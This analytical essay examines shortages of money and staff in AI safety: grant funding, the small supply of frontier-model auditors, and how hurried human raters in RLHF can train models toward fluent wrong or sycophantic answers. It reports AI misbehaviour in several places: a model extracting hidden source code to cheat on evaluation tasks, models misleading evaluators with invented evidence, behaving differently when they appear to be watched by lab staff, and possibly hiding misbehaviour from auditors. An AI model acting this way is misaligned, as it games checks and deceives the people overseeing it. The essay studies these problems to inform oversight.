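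Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth, but he seems to have been right about the Long-Term Future Fund. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* quotes one of the fund's managers, who in September 2023 expected a funding gap of $450,000 a month for the next six months. A commenter on Wentworth's post blamed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given generously to AI safety. FTX's money had drawn people into the field, and when the exchange collapsed, they all applied elsewhere.

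Even then, not everyone agreed that money was the limit. Another commenter on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* had asked staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand money out fast enough. Someone else objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar because less money was available. The Long-Term Future Fund may have been short of both money and grantmakers. One of its former managers wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that a fund run by people with other jobs was not well set up for the number of applications it received.

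Since then, money at the largest funder appears to have grown much faster than staff. A commenter on Wentworth's post put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at just over $70 million in 2022, so $1 billion in 2026 would be about 14 times as much. Hazell estimated from old copies of the team page that its programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. On those figures, each staff member would have about six times as much money to place. This is very rough, because the staff also cover other risks and the $1 billion is a forecast. Larger grants would also offset some of the difference, because doubling a grant's size doesn't double the work.

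Other funders' experience was different. In 2024 Mowshowitz found so many excellent applicants that he expected to run out of money before funding even the obvious ones. More time would have helped him choose better but would not have increased the number of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund again set a limited budget for its 2026 round, $10 million to $20 million for the six recommenders in its main track. Coefficient Giving seems to be short of staff for the kind of grantmaking it now prefers, while several smaller funders seem to have been short of money, time or both.

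### Eight hundred applications in a week

Most of the evidence so far is testimony from people with a stake in the answer, but a British government programme has public figures. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million for research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

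About 13% of applicants made the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant. Of the roughly 740 who got nothing, about 700 did not make the shortlist.

AISI had planned to finish that sort in five working days. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September and scheduled first-stage results for 17 September. The three main answers on each form could total up to 1,200 words, and applicants also listed up to five earlier pieces of research. At about five minutes per form, one person could read the main answers on 800 forms in 67 hours. Spending half an hour on each form would take 400 hours, or a full week for ten people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so a week was enough to read everything, though probably not to look closely at unfamiliar work.

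AISI aimed to give final decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. The trade publication Capacity reported the 60 awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* on 20 February 2026, three months after the planned date. Ministers and officials may have held the news back for the AI Impact Summit, and applicants could have heard privately long before. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* tied the new money to the summit. AISI's announcement gives no date for the end of the first sort.

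The figures fit a shortage of money quite well. While AISI was choosing projects, or soon after, new partners raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and the whole shortlist would have cost about £45 million.

These figures are equally consistent with a shortage of good proposals, since AISI may have found only 101 ideas worth developing and 60 worth funding. They are also consistent with a shortage of time. Each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the programme, so the number of available sponsors could have limited the shortlist to about 100, however many good proposals came in.

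To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how the proposals just below each cut scored, whether AISI would have funded any of the other 41 if it had more money, and how a random sample of the 700 would have done in a full review. The programme's later history doesn't help distinguish them either. AISI had promised another round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. AISI expects to run other academic grants and gives no reason for the change.

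### Which applicants a staff shortage hurts

Small grants are the best documented case. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving usually preferred a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It asked people with smaller projects to try other funders first and come back if they were turned down. It also took into account the time evaluators would spend on a project, which counts more heavily against a small project than a large one.

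According to the commenter who compared funders in 2023, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022 with a median of $239,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 with a median of $19,000. Small applicants therefore relied heavily on a part-time fund that was about to run short of money. The same commenter thought a well-known organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, because both grants need similar paperwork and the organisation is easier to trust. This guess is plausible, but no acceptance rates support it.

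The best evidence about unknown applicants is Mowshowitz's account of his own funding decisions. He felt most confident when somebody he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a big accomplishment. He had no doubt that this favoured insiders, and although he tried to correct for it, he thought he had probably not done enough. He apologised to applicants with great projects whom he might have backed with more time to investigate. Grant evaluators rarely admit this in public, but he was one of twelve recommenders, and money was also short in that round.

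Other evidence is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's call favoured research leaders with a track record and the backing of an established institution, but a funder with unlimited time might have the same preference. Capacity counted Alignment Project grants in eight countries, while applications came from 42. This may be because little-known institutions did badly in a quick initial screening, or because a few countries sent most of the applications.

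The claim that unfamiliar ideas lose out is mostly an inference. Hazell remembers a regular stream of promising ideas that his team never had the staff to explore, and he found that a week spent on a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities. But there is no record of whether the ideas nobody examined were any good.

The move to active grantmaking could change who misses out on funding. Muehlhauser wrote that much of its success so far had come from founders outside his colleagues' immediate networks, so some unknown people may do better when a grantmaker looks for them. People are worse off if their governance idea fills a gap that grantmakers haven't noticed, because the call they could have applied to is closed.

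## Are there enough people to audit frontier AI models?

Outside auditors examine frontier models in several ways. In a pre-release test, they send tasks to a new model over the internet, through an API the developer provides, and see how well it performs. In a document review, they read the developer's own report on a model's risks and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In an embedded assessment, they spend weeks inside the company interviewing staff and studying internal data. In a compliance audit, they check whether the company follows its own safety policy.

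Much of the public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. The UK government also has testers at AISI, and the US government has them at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

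Running a model through a set of tasks takes mostly computing power, but few experts can write tasks hard enough for the newest models and decide what the results mean. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

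### How many auditors would the new rules need?

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

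State laws will add to the demand for auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls this a fairly light requirement because it measures companies against their own promises. The Massachusetts legislature is considering a tougher bill that would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough, but Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass this Congress.

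These duties don't all require the same expertise. Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. That may be too pessimistic, because an experienced auditor from another industry could probably learn to check whether a company followed its written policy. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes much rarer knowledge, and the Massachusetts bill would require that judgement several times a year.

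METR's recent work gives a rough idea of the hours involved. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That is about 27.5 person-weeks for one question at one company. If each of the six companies needed a similar assessment every four months, auditors would have to do 18 a year, which would take about 11 people working 46 weeks each. Covering four kinds of risk would take about 43 people if each kind took as long.

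The estimate of forty-three people rests on an invented schedule and leaves out compliance audits and testing of individual models, and some auditors would want much larger teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team role for role. By that standard, auditing each company would take a broad team of specialists, and two or three people could not do the job even with more time.

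No one appears to have published a count of the people who could audit frontier AI models. METR is assigning six staff to its new arrangement with Anthropic. AISI's technical staff also do research and run grant programmes. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Irwin warns that training more people may take longer than many realise.

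AI developers and their auditors recruit from the same small group. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concluded that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

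METR doesn't seem to be short of money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If its staff and output grow quickly over the next year, the shortage of auditors will look more like a temporary hiring problem. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are planning for slower growth in the number of auditors. Jacobs told Irwin that under their bill the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors.

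### What can auditors test in ten working days?

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it gave METR access to each model for 10 business days. The table compares those evaluations with METR's other work in 2026.

| What METR examined | Time and evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | API access, 38 hard software tasks | Tasks too easy to find the upper limit of the model's abilities |
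| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | API access, including the model's written reasoning | Cheating left no robust measurement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 10 business days, plus Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Relied mainly on Anthropic's information |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 10 business days, five tasks | Did not check compliance with Anthropic's risk thresholds, or assess alignment |
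| Part of Anthropic's August risk report (October) | Anthropic's report only | "Relatively lightweight", with no independent evidence |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research (November) | 11 weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data | Anthropic dropped a planned check and redacted much of the evidence |

The evaluation of Mythos 5 shows the clearest sign of a staff shortage. METR used a minimal set of tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR wrote that it would need to develop additional hard tasks to find the model's limit by testing alone. Experts can write those tasks months before a developer grants access, so more staff would have helped even if the testing period had stayed the same.

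It is harder to tell what limited the testing of Opus 5.5. METR might have run more than five tasks with a larger team, or with the same team and another month. Anthropic controlled METR's access, and METR decided how many people to assign.

METR published at least eight evaluations, reviews and investigations of this kind between 26 August and 9 November 2026. Besides the work on Anthropic, they included an investigation of a hack by OpenAI's agents. In another, one METR employee and one person from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to find holes in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

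Auditors who can't gather their own evidence have to rely on the developer's. For Mythos 5.1, METR used its own tests only to complement what Anthropic had told it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's report alone. The reviewers explained that they began before METR got its fuller access, so a lack of staff wasn't the only reason they relied on it.

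Reading the developer's documents can still be useful. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the survey of model use that Anthropic relied on had a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. A competent reader could find those flaws without testing a model. But a document review can't find problems that the developer missed or left out.

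A shortage of time may also push auditors towards whatever is easy to measure. A computer can score a programming task with a clear right answer, but a person has to read an open-ended research report. METR's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 and about progress at Anthropic are firmest for tasks that a computer can score. However, METR gave a different reason for concentrating on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment. It thought limited capability was the more important reason current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophic loss of control.

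Some models may get no outside test. The evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but none from Google or Meta. This doesn't show that METR was too busy to test Google's and Meta's models, because the list is incomplete, METR needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and other evaluators may have tested them.

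### When developers limit access

More staff would not have helped AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before launch, although comparable US organisations got it. According to the report, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

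METR ran into such limits even while working inside Anthropic. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw that evidence, but outside experts can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

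Tests before release can't answer every question about a model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly. A later model that appeared to misbehave less might be safer, or might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR wrote that auditors can't tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

But better access also creates more work. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done. He said they most need access to people. When METR investigated the hack by OpenAI's agents, its small team had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them enormous. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team turned to AI systems for help. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an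 employee's. If other companies do the same, staff time will probably limit auditors more often than access does.

### Does a release wait for the audit?

At present, a developer doesn't have to wait for an outside audit before releasing a model. METR published its summary of Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the same day Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR had finished testing by then, but it had agreed only to assess the model, and Anthropic decided whether to release it.

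Deeper reviews can arrive much later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, assessed Anthropic's models as they stood 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Between those dates, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

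The Accord may not change this. Its commitments are voluntary, and a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

Illinois will require an audit once a year, while Anthropic alone released new models twice in September 2026. Developers will release and replace many models between audits unless they slow down a great deal. Under the Massachusetts bill, auditors would see models before release, question the company and make recommendations. But a company can reject a recommendation unless someone has the power to enforce it.

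Under these rules, a shortage of auditors would therefore mostly lead to more models being released after a thin audit or none, and to more false approvals. If a law instead made developers wait for an auditor's approval, the same shortage would cause a queue, which would give developers a strong reason to press for quicker audits or look for a less demanding auditor.

### Do independence and better methods matter more than numbers?

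Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that how much an audit can support accountability depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. Critics think today's auditors fall short on at least one of these, and that adding more auditors would not fix the problem.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the auditors' ties to the industry. He found that many of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum were linked to AI companies through their donors and through staff who had moved between the two. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. He also thinks auditors may go easy on a company so that it invites them back. METR has acknowledged part of this problem, noting that its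 willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Tighter conflict-of-interest rules would probably make audits more trustworthy, but they would also rule out some of the few people who know how frontier developers work. When someone at METR had a job offer from Anthropic, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which is possible only if another expert is free. An auditor with more staff can adopt stricter rules, although it would still depend on the company it audits for access and on donors for money.

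In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "auditing" before there is much to audit against. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model might do well on alignment tests only because training has taught it to do well on those tests.

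Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a related problem. When they kept the tasks the same but changed who the model seemed to be talking to, its behaviour changed. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. He said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

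Cotra's argument is a good reason not to expect much from a large, hastily trained workforce, because nobody yet has a reliable checklist to teach. But the argument doesn't show that there are enough auditors. Until the methods improve, auditors have to invent tests as they go, which takes experienced researchers that developers also want to hire.

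## What do models learn when human raters have too little time?

Human raters judge a model's answers during training, whereas auditors examine the model afterward. If an auditor misses a fault, the developer may release the model with it, but if raters keep missing the same kind of fault, training can make the model produce it more often.

### How ratings shape a model

The standard way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it in three stages. First, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Raters then choose which of the model's two answers to the same question they prefer, and the developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the original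 model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

The last stage needs no raters, because the reward model can score answers to questions that no person has looked at. A mistake that raters made on a few thousand pairs can therefore affect answers on many other subjects.

The developer fits the reward model with a simple rule. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers B to A is

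1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

The modeled probability that a rater prefers B to A is the logistic function of B's reward minus A's. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If many raters compare the same pair and a share p of them prefer B, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Fitting uses only the raters' choices, so correctness affects the reward only if it affected those choices.

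Raters don't have the time to compare every pair of answers, so someone has to decide which pairs they see. Each comparison also takes time. According to *DxHF* (2025), a rater has to understand the conversation so far, read both answers and weigh several differences between them to record one preference.

### An invented example: three minutes or ten

Suppose a model can give two answers to a question, one fluent but wrong and the other plain but correct. Raters prefer the fluent answer unless they spot the error. They spot it within t minutes with probability 1 − exp(−t/10). Before the final stage of training, the model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time.

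*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of that final stage, in which training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(β × gap). The gap is the wrong answer's reward minus the correct answer's, and β measures how hard the developer trains for reward. The last column of the table uses β = 3.

| Minutes per rating | Ratings in 100 hours | Choices favouring the wrong answer | Reward gap | Wrong answers after training |
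|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 74% | +1.05 | 91% |
| 7 | about 860 | 50% | −0.01 | 29% |
| 10 | 600 | 37% | −0.54 | 8% |
| 20 | 300 | 14% | −1.85 | under 1% |

The gap changes sign at just under 7 minutes. The raters' choices train the model to make the error more often when they have less time than that, and less often when they have more.

Collecting more 3-minute ratings doesn't help. With 100 hours of work, the estimated gap is 1.05 ± 0.10 from 3-minute ratings and −0.54 ± 0.17 from 10-minute ratings. The 3-minute estimate is more precise because it uses more ratings, but it favours the wrong answer. Buying ten times as many 3-minute ratings would make the developer more certain of that wrong answer.

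Some common quality checks would also mislead the developer. Two 3-minute raters agree with each other 62% of the time, and two 10-minute raters only 53%, so a developer who used agreement to measure quality would choose the shorter time limit. Taking the majority vote of three hurried raters makes things worse, because the wrong answer wins 83% of the time. Letting raters share what they find would work better. If three people spend 3 minutes each and anyone who spots the error tells the others, the group catches it 59% of the time.

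In the earlier model of noisy reviews, each reviewer's errors were independent, so averaging reduced them. Here the raters tend to make the same mistake because they all run out of time on the same difficult check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that if stress from working conditions pushes many raters' judgements in the same direction, averaging more ratings won't remove the bias. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it.

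The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent wrong answer as a common error in rating data, and suggests fact-checking and expert raters as remedies. But the 7-minute threshold comes entirely from the invented detection rate. Raters may notice some errors at once and still miss others after an hour.

### How long do raters actually take?

Published rating times are often short. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, using online research. They averaged about 2.4 minutes per rating and were right 75% of the time. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes.

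In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each on six qualities. Raters' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 550 words a minute, even if they spent no time deciding on the ratings. The researchers kept the data from one unusually fast rater, a professional reader whose pace was steady and whose ratings did not skew the overall results. Keeping those ratings is reasonable for a question of taste, but it would be less reassuring if raters had needed to find errors in the stories.

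Raters may choose quickly because they have a strong preference or because they didn't read carefully. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theory of decision-making in which response time indicates how strong a preference is, and shows that response times can make reward models more accurate. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was only a weak signal in its dataset, and suggested that raters may skim long texts. A developer who treats every fast choice as a strong preference could therefore give extra weight to ratings from people who didn't read the answers.

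### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge 250 answers from before the RLHF training and 250 from after it. In one task, 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in that time. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

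| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

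Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after the models were trained. They used the full 3 minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more convincing, and wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

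The time limits applied only to the people judging the models, and the training rewards came from other sources. One reading reward imitated people who judged answers without a time limit, and the other imitated users of a public website for comparing chatbots. The programming reward was closest to hurried human judgement. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The experiment therefore shows that hurried people had more trouble judging the trained models, but not that hurried ratings caused the trouble.

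The reading results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored answers about a story without seeing the story. The model being trained saw only a shortened version, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

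Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading set-ups with the full story, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The original programming experiment has a milder version of the same fault, since its code cut short roughly a third of the problems.

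Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That is partly fair, because a rater with 3 minutes may never open a long source document. On that view, the original experiment is an extreme case of a capacity shortage, in which the judge cannot check anything. The repaired version gives the judge the source, and training then improves accuracy. This fits the invented example, although the newer model may explain part of the improvement. But Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as standard practice, and most developers would make sure that the model and its judge could see the source. The error rates in the table are therefore poor estimates of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

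Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence that ordinary reward models can favour wrong answers. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or objection, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from more candidates, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

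Their mathematical analysis assumes an unlimited number of ratings, so collecting more would not remove the bias. More time per rating might help a rater who shares the user's misconception, because they could look up the facts, but a rater who simply prefers supportive answers may make the same choice after ten minutes. None of these studies trained the same model on quick ratings and on slower ones and compared the results, which would be the most direct test of whether rating time matters.

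### Which answers do people get to rate?

Developers can also save rater time by selecting which cases people rate. Each method of triage leaves out different cases.

One way to learn more from each rating is to ask people about the pairs where the model is least certain. *ActiveDPO* (2025) does this and also favours pairs unlike those that people have already rated. But people then see fewer of the pairs where the model is confident, including those where it is wrong.

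The gain may also be small. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar method with choosing pairs at random and found no consistent improvement, although the method made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model from occasional large losses of general ability. The experiments used AI judges and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models or human raters. Even so, random selection is a sensible default, because it takes little computation and doesn't systematically hide any kind of case from the raters.

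Researchers disagree about whether difficult pairs are worth keeping. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) got its best results by keeping the 10% to 15% of pairs whose two answers had the closest rewards. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that very difficult pairs made models worse and recommended removing them. Part of the disagreement is about what "difficult" means. In the second paper, a pair is difficult if the model predicts the human choice poorly. Some of those choices will be mistakes, but others may come from the few raters who noticed something the rest missed. In the invented example, only 26% of raters given 3 minutes spot the error. A reward model trained on all the ratings would predict their choices worst, so a filter that removes poorly predicted choices would remove the correct ones first.

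Both methods select from pairs that already have labels, so they mainly save training time. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* also reports that larger models can benefit from harder examples, so a filter that suits a small model may discard examples that would help a larger one.

Developers can also drop items on which raters disagree with each other or with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer "much better", which gives a clearer test but leaves out the close calls.

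Close calls can contain useful information. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements between raters came from causes such as unclear tasks or different tastes in style, rather than simple noise. Dropping the items that raters disagree on hides unclear instructions or differences in what people want. When raters have too little time, dropping these items can also strengthen the wrong lesson. In the invented example, if three raters with 3 minutes each judge every pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, 96% of those verdicts favour the wrong answer. With 10 minutes each, 84% of the unanimous verdicts favour the correct one.

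Removing unreliable raters instead of disputed items can also change the training target. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters' judgements leaned in a particular direction, so excluding them shifted the results as well as reducing noise. The new verdicts may be better, but the remaining raters' consistency isn't enough to show that, because a person can make the same mistake every time.

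### Sending only some items to people

The largest savings come from letting an AI system label most items and sending the rest to people. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label every pair of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and looked for pairs where the two disagreed. People labelled many of these pairs, but the system automatically reversed the original label where the reward model disagreed with it most strongly. The final labels matched human ones about as well as full human labelling would have, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

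The pairs that people don't see are mostly those where the AI label and the reward model agree. People checked a sample of these pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to catch a general misunderstanding of the task, but probably not a rare error that the language model makes consistently and the reward model has learned from it.

Jain and colleagues' figures show how many errors can get through this way. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. They sent people only the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 71.3%, so using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see search results and evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

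This was a real improvement and took about 15% of the rating work. But the figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors and that about 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences it was confident about, which nobody would have checked. In ordinary use, the developer would also have no human ratings to reveal these errors, which is the selective labels problem again.

The method has not worked as well on a wider range of tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested it on 3,957 items, including attempts at deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They chose tasks because AI models found them hard. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. If the researchers had always known which of the two to trust, they would have reached 78%. The methods they tried for choosing between them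 did slightly worse on average than using whichever was better overall.

Giving the raters AI help didn't solve this. When Sonnet suggested possible answers, raters were 20.6% accurate on the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7% without the suggestions. If a developer relies on people to catch what the AI misses, a tool that speeds them up can make them worse at it.

### Do developers still need human raters?

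Developers now have several ways to train models with fewer human ratings, and some raters expect to lose their jobs. According to Business Standard, WIRED reported on internal documents suggesting that a Google contractor was training an AI system that could replace its raters.

Rewards based on automatic checks have most clearly reduced the need for raters. A proof checker can verify a proof and a set of tests can check a program, and neither makes more mistakes after hours of use. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in this kind of reward means someone specified the check badly, whereas a reward model can be biased because it has accurately learned what raters prefer.

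People still have to write automatic checks. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was fully automatic, but it was weak because it used only two easy tests. The complete test sets averaged 34 tests per problem, and people wrote them without a time limit. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Automatic checking therefore moves much of the human work from rating answers to writing tests, where an hour of careful work can improve every later score.

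Written rubrics work in a similar way for tasks without a single right answer. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and an AI system grades answers against the list. The expert can spend a whole day on a rubric that the grader then uses thousands of times, whereas no developer could have experts spend a day on each individual rating. But the grader will give no credit for anything the expert forgot to list.

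AI raters can also judge answers directly, without a 3-minute limit, but they may share the blind spots of the model they are judging. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to make mistakes on the same items, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the models' mistakes and people's. A second AI model was therefore less useful than people for catching the first one's errors, even though people were slightly less accurate overall.

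People also still decide what counts as success. Jain and colleagues scored their AI fact-checker against labels from high-quality human raters, and Xu and colleagues measured their savings by how well the final labels matched human preferences. No automatic test can settle how cautious medical advice should be, or when a refusal does more harm than an answer. People have to decide, either by comparing answers or by writing the rules that an AI grader applies. This may take far fewer hours of human judgement than it once did, but a mistake made in a hurry at this stage will affect every answer the grader scores.

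## What happens to incident reports that nobody has time to read?

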